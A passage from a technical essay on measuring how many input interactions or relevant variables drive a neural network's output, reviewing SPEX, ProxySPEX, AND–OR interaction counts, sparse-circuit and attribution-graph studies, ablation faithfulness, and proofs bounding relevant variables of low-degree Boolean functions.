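|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, 16–31 words | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Review, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
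| Review, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX does about as well as the fixed-order indices on short texts and still runs on texts where those indices require too much computation. It also beats the additive methods in every row, though only barely on the longer DROP passages. SHAP, the best-known method for scoring single words, does far worse here than either additive method. Its scores add up to the output on the full text and aren't meant to predict the output on heavily masked versions.

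The lists get shorter as the reviews get longer, from 209 interactions to 82. This is probably because the number of bins stays at 256 while more small coefficients fall into them, so SPEX detects less. A review of 1,500 words is unlikely to involve fewer interactions than one of 25. A reader who checked all 82 interactions would still miss 29 percent of the variance. For the longer DROP passages, a reader who checked the whole list would miss 52 percent. These lists are good summaries, but they don't support the claim that no other interactions matter.

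These lists are also fairly narrow. A random mask removes about half the words, so faithfulness mostly measures how well a list predicts the model's response to fragments of a single review. Explaining another review takes another 40,000 or so calls and produces a separate list.

A score can have a short list of interactions even if the verdict based on it does not. If 21 variables each cast a vote, the total has 21 Fourier terms, but the majority has 1,048,576, one for every odd-sized set of variables.

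Some of the individual entries are convincing. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest interaction of order 3 was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In a modified trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92 percent of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever".

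*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two explanations. Replacing "trolley" with words like "tram" hardly changed the answers, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the error rate close to zero. This is better evidence than faithfulness on masked text, because the modified prompts were still complete sentences. However, changing four words also makes the prompt less like the famous puzzle overall, so the test doesn't prove that this exact combination was responsible. The explanation also doesn't carry over to Llama-3.2-3B. That model failed about as often on the same problem, but SPEX identified different words, including "you haven't yet" in the last sentence.

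### Interactions that come with their subsets

Forty thousand calls are feasible for a small classifier but take a lot of compute for a large language model. Butler and colleagues reduced the number about tenfold with ProxySPEX, which also uses the fact that when a large interaction is on the list, most of its subsets tend to be there too.

They measured this by taking the k largest coefficients, removing one variable at a time from each coefficient's set of variables, and counting how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the k largest. Suppose the list consists of the constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₃. Removing x₃ from x₁x₃ leaves x₁, which is on the list, but removing x₁ leaves x₃, which isn't, so x₁x₃ scores ½. The other three entries score 1, and the average is 7/8. On sentiment and image-captioning inputs where SPEX reached a faithfulness above 0.9, this average was consistently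 above 80 percent.

That figure somewhat overstates the pattern. A single variable scores 1 whenever the constant is on the list, so a list with many single variables gets a high rate even if its pairs and triples score low. SPEX also decodes small sets more reliably than large ones, which may raise the rate further. Butler and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of interactions whose subsets are all on the list. This share fell somewhat as the lists grew, but they found it still strongly supported the pattern.

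ProxySPEX uses the pattern by fitting boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on random masks. Each tree in the sequence corrects errors left by the previous ones. A tree splits the data on one variable at a time, choosing whichever split helps most at that moment, so it can learn

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

in stages. It first splits on x₁, which affects the average output. Where x₁ = +1, the function becomes 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so x₂ now affects the average, and after a split on x₂ the same is true of x₃. With x₁x₂x₃ alone, no first split reduces the error at all, and the tree has nothing to guide it to the right variables.

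The fitted trees approximate the language model and take little compute to run, and their Fourier coefficients are easy to calculate exactly. At each split on xᵢ, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients of sets without xᵢ, and half the difference gives those of the same sets with xᵢ added. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of a much longer list, both for reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images. ProxySPEX needed a tenth as many model calls as SPEX, but fitting the trees takes time, so overall it was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a model that compares images with captions.

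ProxySPEX has trouble finding a large interaction when its subsets don't also interact. Butler and colleagues built a test function from ten random sets of five variables, with no smaller interactions, and boosted trees did poorly on it. If a model's hidden behavior depended on a parity of five words, ProxySPEX would probably miss it, while SPEX would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

### Attention heads as variables

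Variables can be anything researchers can remove, including parts of the network. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. These heads move information between tokens, and the model has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three separately, with 96 heads as variables each time. To remove a head, they set its output to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate.

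The function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Measuring it for 5,000 random subsets of heads took about two and a half hours on one GPU, and the function fitted to these measurements was used to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with an additive fit or with the best of 5,000 random choices. This held for all three groups of layers and every level of pruning tested. Each test question is worth nearly a percentage point, so small gaps between the methods mean little, but the consistency is encouraging.

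In the early layers, heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in later layers, and most of that share came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Additive explanations may therefore be adequate near the input but fail near the output.

This study comes closer to the aims of mechanistic interpretability than the experiments with masked words, because it is about the network's parts and covers 120 questions instead of one input. But its list of interactions is for average accuracy, and a combination of heads that matters for only one question changes that average by less than one percentage point.

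### One function, two lengths of list

All the lists so far count Fourier terms. An AND has many of these but only a single term in the AND expansion, as noted earlier, and for a parity it is the other way around. With zᵢ = 1 for on and 0 for off, xᵢ = 2zᵢ − 1, and the parity of two variables becomes

x₁x₂ = (2z₁ − 1)(2z₂ − 1) = 1 − 2z₁ − 2z₂ + 4z₁z₂.

One Fourier term becomes four AND terms. In general, a parity of k variables has 2ᵏ AND terms. The OR of k variables, which equals 1 if at least one of them is on, has many terms in both expansions.

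| Function of ten variables | AND terms | Fourier terms | Degree | Junta size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| Parity | 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| OR | 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |

The degree stays the same because rewriting a product produces only products of some or all of its variables, which can't raise the degree. The conversion also works in reverse, so the degree can't fall either. Junta size depends only on the function's outputs, so it doesn't change with how the function is written.

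The AND count also depends on which state of a feature is coded as 1. If zᵢ = 1 meant that feature i is off, the OR would need just two terms, a constant and one product. The Fourier count stays the same when +1 and −1 are swapped for a variable, because the swap only changes the signs of some coefficients.

A claim like "these forty interactions are all there are" is therefore incomplete without specifying the expansion. Low order limits how much the number of interactions can grow when the expansion changes. A product of d variables in one expansion becomes at most 2ᵈ terms in the other, so forty interactions of order 3 or less become at most 320. For interactions of order up to 10, the limit is 40,960.

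The encoding also suggests an explanation for the regularity behind ProxySPEX. Written in Fourier terms, an AND of five words becomes 32 coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the five words. If a model's response to a text were a sum of a few ANDs, its large Fourier coefficients would come with their subsets, much as Butler and colleagues observed. Some of the 200 entries on a ProxySPEX list could then be fragments of a much shorter list of ANDs. Kang and colleagues give a formula for converting Fourier coefficients into AND weights, which in the notation used here is

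a(S) = 2^|S| · Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · c(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

Searching for the AND terms directly is harder. A previous algorithm by Kang and others tried this and failed in practice because the AND expansion amplifies measurement error, as in the earlier example with 100 features. SPEX therefore searches for Fourier terms first, and any conversion to AND terms happens afterward.

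### Sparse AND interactions

A separate group of researchers around Quanshi Zhang has argued for several years that the AND expansion is the right place to look for short lists. "All three of these image patches are visible" or "all four of these words are present" is easier to understand than "an even number of these four words are missing". In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why such lists should be short. They proved a bound on the number of AND interactions under three conditions:

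- The network has no interactions above some order M.
- On average, its confidence in the correct answer rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Confidence doesn't collapse when parts of the input are masked. If ū(m) is the average gain in confidence from showing m of the n variables, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) for every smaller number m′ and some constant p.

In the proof, the average ū(m) is a weighted sum of the total effects of each order, because an interaction of order k contributes whenever all k of its variables are among the m visible ones. The third condition implies that ū(n) is at most nᵖ times ū(1). From this bound, Ren and colleagues derive that the total effect of each order grows roughly like nᵖ, with a correction to the exponent. If most effects of one order have the same sign, a limited total means that only a limited number of interactions of that order can be strong.

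The main gap in this argument is that thousands of strong positive and negative effects can cancel, leaving a small total. The bound accounts for this by dividing by the fraction of the total strength that remains after cancellation. If 1 percent remains, the bound permits 100 times as many interactions as it would with no cancellation.

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences with three language models, treating ten words in each sentence as variables. Between 85 and 90 percent of the sentences met the second condition, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. They counted an interaction as strong if its weight was at least 5 percent of the largest weight. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, an average of 29 were strong in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B. These counts were well below the theoretical bound, which averaged between 184 and 293. Sentences that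 violated the second condition had longer lists, but these still averaged only 43 to 80 interactions.

"Sparse" is again approximate, and harder to judge than for a Fourier list. Parseval's identity doesn't apply to the AND expansion, so the discarded weights don't directly give the error. Nearly a thousand discarded weights of just under 5 percent each could add up to many times the largest one if they had the same sign. Ten words are also too few to show how the length of the list grows with n, which is what the bound is about.

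Ren and colleagues give several examples of functions that violate their conditions and have long lists of interactions, including parities and large ORs. By their 5 percent rule, a parity of ten words would have 386 strong AND interactions. They consider parity untypical of classification tasks, which seems fair for recognizing dogs. It is less clear for language models, since the calculation with months described earlier has a similar structure. Large ORs are more ordinary. For example, a network might recognize sky if any one of many patches is blue, and the AND expansion would split this simple rule into a huge number of interactions. Ren and colleagues suggest treating such an OR as a single concept and removing it before counting the remaining interactions.

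Later work builds this idea into the method by using AND and OR interactions together. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tested the method on newer models from the Qwen2.5, Llama-2 and Gemma-3 families, with 20 inputs for each of four combinations of model and dataset. In every case, a few interactions had large weights and the great majority were close to zero. The combined AND–OR model also closely reproduced the language models' outputs over all maskings of the chosen words.

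A theorem guarantees the close match when all the extracted interactions are kept, so the more important finding is that the lists are short. Their shortness depends partly on the method. For each masking, the procedure splits the output into a part explained by ANDs and a part explained by ORs, and it sets these splits to minimize the total size of the weights. With ten words, it has about 2,000 possible terms to describe 1,024 outputs. A short list found this way is still a valid description of the outputs, but it is weaker evidence that the network itself computes those particular ANDs and ORs.

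Exact extraction also requires the output on all 2ⁿ maskings of the n variables, so it works only when n is small. Zhang and colleagues argue that fewer than ten important pieces of text are often enough to explain a prediction. But someone has to choose those pieces before the search starts, and the resulting list can't include interactions with any word left out.

Their main experiment tracked the interactions during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on example answers. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects nearly canceled. The remaining interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of them, weighted by strength, also appeared in a second model with a different architecture. With further training, many new high-order interactions emerged, and their effects again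 mostly canceled. The bound by Ren and colleagues is weakest in this situation, so a list that is short early in fine-tuning may not stay short.

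## The case for dependence on few inputs

If a behavior depends on only ten variables, running the network on all 1,024 settings gives the output in every possible case, so we don't need a list of interactions to predict it.

The cost of this kind of test depends only on k, the number of relevant variables:

| Relevant variables | Cases | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
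| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

A network may have 34 million features, but if only twenty of them determine the output, a program can run the network on all of their roughly one million combinations while holding the other features fixed at any values. This also finds rare cases, such as an AND of all twenty variables, that a low-order approximation would miss. Each output comes directly from running the network, so errors don't build up as they can with AND weights. A small junta size also bounds the degree and the sparsity, as shown earlier.

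Forty variables are too many for this approach unless each run is very fast. But if the function has degree at most three, meaning that the variables interact in groups of at most three, 10,701 runs are enough to determine all 1.1 trillion outputs.

The difficulty is knowing which variables are relevant. If a function depends on twenty-one variables and its table includes only twenty, the table covers only half the cases, and the output in the other half could be anything.

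### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Researchers who study circuits look for the relevant variables inside the network. They pick a narrow behavior and search for a small set of parts that can produce it. To test a set, they replace the activity of the other parts with something uninformative, which is called ablation, and check whether the behavior remains. Pruning attention heads with ProxySPEX was a coarse version of this procedure.

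In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to the whole internal state and circuits tend to be large. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

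The models learned to predict Python code. The group wrote 20 tasks that each offer a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the internal state, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The algorithm deleted nodes by freezing each one at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation).

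Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same loss on Python code. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where it determines the closing quote. The behavior depends on one binary variable, the quote type, so its truth table has two rows.

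Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. When they ablated only the circuits, performance on the tasks dropped severely. The reverse test adds information because a small circuit that reproduces a behavior could be one of several available to the model.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about prompts outside the original task is better evidence for a circuit than a low loss on that task.

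For the bracket circuit, too, the number of inputs depends on what one counts. The circuit has only a handful of nodes, but the average depends on every token in the context, which can be 256 tokens long. One of the nodes has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Ten variables with three levels each have 59,049 settings, compared with 1,024 for ten variables with two levels. Gao and colleagues found that they could often, but not always, force all of a circuit's nodes to take just two values.

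Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the group doesn't expect to build frontier models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. In preliminary results, changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

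### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) worked with existing dense models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) from a small number of active features. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original model was more than 80 percent confident.

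To match the original model more closely on a single prompt, the group adds back the transcoder's exact errors on that prompt and freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. This guarantees that the resulting model gives exactly the original output, so the useful measurement is how much of the influence on that output comes from understandable features and how much comes from the error terms.

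An attribution graph shows this influence, with tokens, active features and errors as nodes. The group prunes minor nodes from the graph and counts their influence as error, but doesn't ablate them in the model. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean no influence from errors. With 55 nodes the score was 0.70, and with 27 it was 0.58. Testing every setting of 55 on/off variables would take over a million years at a thousand runs per second. Many of the nodes are intermediate steps that depend on others, so the number of independent variables is smaller, but the 55-node graph also leaves 30 percent of the influence unexplained.

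Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another, calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the upstream feature. The graph-based model also predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew considerably over further layers. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that a cross-layer transcoder can collapse a chain of steps into one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder matched the behavior with a sum of one-step circuits.

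Freezing the attention patterns can make a relevant input look irrelevant. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the graph shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word affects the output mainly by influencing where the model attends, which the graph doesn't include.

Their study of addition comes closest to the ideal of trying every case. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Within this set of prompts, the plots describe the features completely. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It depends only on the two final digits, so it has only 100 cases. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the final digit was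 wrong. The plots required no assumption about the order or number of interactions, but they do assume a fixed prompt format and don't show what the same features do in other text.

### What ablation shows about the remaining parts

Suppose J is the set of k variables that a researcher keeps, and the others are fixed at some values z. The ablated network then computes

g(x) = f(x_J, z),

where x_J stands for the values of the kept variables. The function g has at most k relevant variables no matter what f is, so a small circuit can't by itself show that the original network depends on few parts. The evidence comes from the agreement between g and f on the inputs that the researcher tests. For the other variables to be truly irrelevant, the output must stay the same at every one of their settings, and ablation with fixed values tries only one.

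In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found that this gap matters in practice. Drori trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller than those of a dense model. One task used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. Let x₁ and x₂ be the genders of the first and second names, coded as +1 or −1, so the correct answer is x₁. The names always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit that computes −x₂ is right on all of them even though it uses the wrong name.

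Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those runs found only the −x₂ circuit, which failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of those prompts right, so it can't have been relying on −x₂. Both circuits depend on one variable, so each has a table with two rows, and a low loss on the pruning prompts doesn't distinguish between them.

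The algorithm even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Even 1,000 nodes would allow more than 10⁵⁷ sets of 30, so it is not very surprising that a search guided by loss can find a set that works once the other nodes are removed. Some nodes also changed their function, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned model.

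The number of parts that seem to matter also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, and estimated that mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task instead of 10. A researcher who replied to the post had generally found smaller circuits with mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that their circuits don't fully meet causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on other inputs must be possible without harming performance. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. But they argued that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This kind of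 argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance.

They are weaker for a circuit found by search, because the search can pick out the rare cases in which unnatural activations help. The reverse test is a better safeguard, since ablating parts that the full model doesn't use should do little harm. Drori concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about weight-sparse training itself. Drori also expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because pruning them doesn't directly optimize the final loss.

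Replacing the other variables with random values tests more of their settings. Keep x_J, draw the other variables at random twice, and compare the two outputs. Terms of the Fourier expansion that use only variables in J are equal in both runs and cancel. Every other term contributes its squared coefficient once per run, so

½ · average squared difference = Σ c(S)², summed over all sets S not contained in J.

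This sum is the variance that no function of the kept variables can reproduce. For outputs of +1 and −1, the chance that the two outputs differ is half the sum. If 3,000 such comparisons show no difference, that chance is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The output could still depend on the other variables, since the effect of an AND of twenty of them would appear in only about one comparison in 500,000.

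Another reply to Drori's post proposes searching for the worst case. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimizer then chooses which of the others to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. This prevents a circuit from relying on deletions whose effects happen to cancel. It is also closer to the definition of irrelevance, which covers every setting, though failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

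### Few inputs to a neuron, many inputs to the model

A network whose units each have few inputs can still depend on many variables. If each unit has r inputs, a unit L layers up can depend on as many as rᴸ variables. For example, a seven-layer tree of majority votes, each among three inputs, has 2,187 relevant variables. Each of its 1,093 units has a table of only eight rows, so 8,744 checks determine what every unit does, whereas a table for the whole tree would have 2²¹⁸⁷ rows. Even when we know what every unit does, questions about the whole network can be hard. For an arbitrary network of such units, deciding whether any input turns the output on is NP-complete.

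In the weight-sparse models, the four main components of the quote circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of those edges. Gao and colleagues think that someone could have understood this circuit without data from the task. Doing the same for the bracket circuit would be much harder, because its six channels have 283 edges and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have an understandable function of their own, but also that one weight can take part in many circuits.

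In dense models, the number of inputs to a feature depends on which connections one includes. Ameisen and colleagues found that nearly all pairs of features in their transcoders have some weight between them, and that this weight can be large even when the two features are never active together. They call this interference. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active made the strongest connections much easier to interpret. However, a list of only these connections describes ordinary text, and an unusual input could activate a pair of features that the list leaves out.

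Several groups returned to individual neurons in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons are understandable without a second network to untangle them. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, where a mode is a group of contexts in which the neuron plays the same role in the surrounding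 circuit.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's internal state. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so contexts that seem unrelated can require the same output.

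These findings are about how many roles a neuron has, not how many inputs it depends on. A neuron that computes the OR of a hundred features has one role and a hundred relevant variables. A neuron with few roles is easy to describe, but it can still have too many inputs for us to try every combination.

A whole model also needs many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was 12 percent after including a group of neurons that is active on every token, which the original test had left untouched. Different tokens need different neurons, so the set needed across all text is larger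 still.

Single facts don't seem to depend on just a few neurons either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This kind of redundancy can mislead anyone who ablates one part at a time. If two active neurons are each enough to produce an answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, so only a test that removes both will show that they are relevant.

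## Two-valued outputs: low degree forces few variables

Testing with random values can miss a variable that affects the output on only a few inputs, such as one of the twenty variables in a large AND. If the output has only two values and the degree is low, no variable can hide in this way, because every relevant variable changes the output on a sizable share of all inputs. There is also a limit on how much all the variables together can change the output, so only a few of them can be relevant. Nisan and Szegedy (1994), in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials*, made this argument precise. In its usual modern form, their theorem is:

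A function with outputs +1 and −1 and degree d ≥ 1 has at most d·2^(d−1) relevant variables.

The bound doesn't depend on the total number of variables. If a verdict such as "refuses" or "complies" has degree 2, it depends on at most four features, whether the dictionary contains a hundred features or 34 million.

### The proof

The first step is an upper limit on the sum of all influences, which is the average sensitivity. By the formula given earlier for that average,

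sum of influences = Σ |S| · c(S)² ≤ d · Σ c(S)² = d.

The inequality holds because no interaction has more than d variables. The final equality follows from Parseval's identity because the squared output is always 1.

Now take a relevant variable xᵢ, and let Dᵢ be half the difference between f with xᵢ = +1 and f with xᵢ = −1. As in the derivation of the influence formula, only the terms containing xᵢ remain, each with xᵢ removed, so Dᵢ is a polynomial in the other variables with degree at most d − 1. It isn't zero everywhere, because xᵢ is relevant.

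A polynomial of low degree that isn't zero everywhere can't be zero on nearly all inputs. Suppose its degree is k, and choose an interaction S with k variables. Fix every variable outside S at any value. This can merge terms, but another term could merge with x_S only if its set contained all of S and at least one more variable, and no interaction has more than k variables. The coefficient of x_S therefore doesn't change, so the remaining function of k variables is nonzero on at least one of their 2ᵏ settings. This holds however the outside variables are fixed, so the polynomial is nonzero on at least a 2⁻ᵏ share of all inputs. For Dᵢ, that share is at least 2^(1−d).

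The next step is the one that needs two-valued outputs. With outputs of ±1, Dᵢ² is exactly 1 wherever Dᵢ is nonzero, so the influence of xᵢ is just the share of inputs where Dᵢ is nonzero. Hence

influence of xᵢ ≥ 2^(1−d).

If k variables are relevant, their influences add up to at least k·2^(1−d) and at most d, so k ≤ d·2^(d−1).

The average of n variables shows why the argument fails for real-valued outputs. Dᵢ is never zero, but it equals 1/n on every input, so its square is only 1/n². The n influences therefore add up to 1/n, which is within the limit of 1 however large n is. If the outputs can be any numbers between −1 and 1, a low-degree function is still close to a junta, as *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) explains, but it needn't be one exactly.

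Nisan and Szegedy proved the slightly weaker bound d·2^d because they used degree d for Dᵢ, where d − 1 is enough. Wellens (2019), *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*, gives the short proof with the better constant.

Cryptographers found the same bound in a different way. In *Autocorrelation Coefficients and Correlation Immunity of Boolean Functions*, Tarannikov, Korolev and Botev studied stream cipher functions, where the function's output gives no information about any small group of input bits. These functions have no small interactions. Multiplying such a function by the parity of all n variables replaces each set in its Fourier expansion with the set of all the other variables, so the product has no large interactions. The paper's limit on the number of variables then becomes d·2^(d−1).

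The degree here has to be taken over the real numbers. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the parity of n bits is their sum and has degree 1. Potapov (2024), in *On the number of relevant variables for discrete functions*, uses this example to point out that a low degree modulo 2 doesn't limit the number of relevant variables.

### Finding the relevant variables

The lower limit on influence also helps detect missing relevant variables. The earlier test keeps a set J of variables fixed, draws the others at random twice and compares the two outputs. The outputs differ with probability equal to half the sum of the squared coefficients of all interactions not contained in J. If J leaves out a relevant variable, this sum is at least that variable's influence, which is at least 2¹⁻ᵈ, so the outputs differ with probability at least 2⁻ᵈ.

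For degree 5, that is one comparison in 32. If J left out a relevant variable, the chance of seeing no difference in 3,000 comparisons would be below 10⁻⁴¹. For degree 9, it would still be about 0.3 percent. If the bound on degree is correct, seeing no difference in 3,000 comparisons therefore shows that there are almost certainly none. Without a bound, it would show only that differences are rare.

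Once J is known, trying every setting of its variables is practical only for very low degrees. At degree 3 there are at most 12 relevant variables, which have 4,096 settings. At degree 4 there can be 32 variables, and checking their 4.3 billion settings at a thousand runs per second would take 50 days. At degree 5 there can be 80, which have far too many settings to check. But because the function has degree 5, its values on the settings with at most five variables on determine all its other values. There are about 25.7 million of these settings, and checking them at the same rate would take seven hours.

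The limit is smaller for a function whose output rarely changes when a single input is flipped, because the proof shows that the number of relevant variables is at most the average sensitivity times 2^(d−1). A function of degree 10 with an average sensitivity of 2 has at most 1,024 relevant variables, compared with 5,120 for degree 10 in general. A bias toward low sensitivity, which researchers have found in transformers, would therefore lower the limit for any two-valued function that also has low degree.

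### From d·2^(d−1) to a multiple of 2^d

For 24 years nobody knew whether the factor d was necessary. Chiarelli and colleagues removed it by proving that a two-valued function of degree d has at most 6.614·2^d relevant variables.

Their proof replaces influence with a weight that depends on each variable's own degree. Let dᵢ be the order of the largest interaction that contains xᵢ, and give xᵢ the weight 2^(−dᵢ) if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Every relevant variable then has weight at least 2^(−d), so a function with total weight W has at most W·2^d relevant variables. It remains to bound W by a constant that doesn't depend on d.

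To do this, Chiarelli and colleagues fix some of the variables and compare the weights before and after. They choose a hitting set, a set H of variables that includes at least one member of every interaction of order d. Fixing the variables in H removes at least one variable from each of these interactions, so the remaining function has degree at most d − 1. If H is as small as possible, each of its variables belongs to an interaction of order d and has weight exactly 2⁻ᵈ, so fixing H removes a total weight of |H|·2⁻ᵈ.

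The other variables lose no weight on average. Suppose one fixes a single variable xⱼ, and consider the largest interactions that contain xᵢ.

- If one of these interactions doesn't contain xⱼ, it survives whether xⱼ is +1 or −1, and the weight of xᵢ stays the same.
- If all of them contain xⱼ, then dᵢ falls by at least 1 in both cases. The variable xᵢ is still relevant in at least one case, where its weight at least doubles, so the average over the two cases is no lower than before.

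Repeating this for every variable in H gives a relation between successive degrees. If W_d is the largest total weight of any two-valued function of degree at most d, then

W_d ≤ W_(d−1) + |H| · 2⁻ᵈ.

A hitting set never needs more than d³ variables, as explained below. The sum of d³/2ᵈ over all degrees is 26. The influence argument gives W_d ≤ d/2, which is a better bound for small degrees. Chiarelli and colleagues use it up to degree 11, where it gives 5.5, and the terms for all higher degrees add 1.114, for a total of 6.614.

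The proof uses the two-valued outputs to limit the size of H. In the average of n variables, each variable is an interaction of order 1, so the only hitting set contains all n of them. For a two-valued function, we can choose interactions of order d that have no variables in common until every other interaction of order d shares a variable with one already chosen. Their variables then form a hitting set. On any input, each chosen interaction contains a group of variables that reverses the output when flipped together, because the interaction's coefficient stays nonzero whatever values the outside variables have. The number of chosen interactions is therefore at most the function's block sensitivity, which is the largest number of non-overlapping groups that can each reverse the output on the same input.

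Nisan and Szegedy proved that a function of degree d has block sensitivity at most 2d². Suppose that, at some input, there are b disjoint groups of variables such that flipping any one group changes the output. Treat each group as a single switch, and relabel the outputs so that the function is 0 with all switches off and 1 with exactly one on. Averaging the output over all settings with the same number of switches on gives a polynomial in that number, with degree at most d. This polynomial stays between 0 and 1 at every whole number from 0 to b, but climbs from 0 to 1 in the first step. By a classical inequality of Markov, a polynomial this steep can stay within these limits only if its degree is at least about √b.

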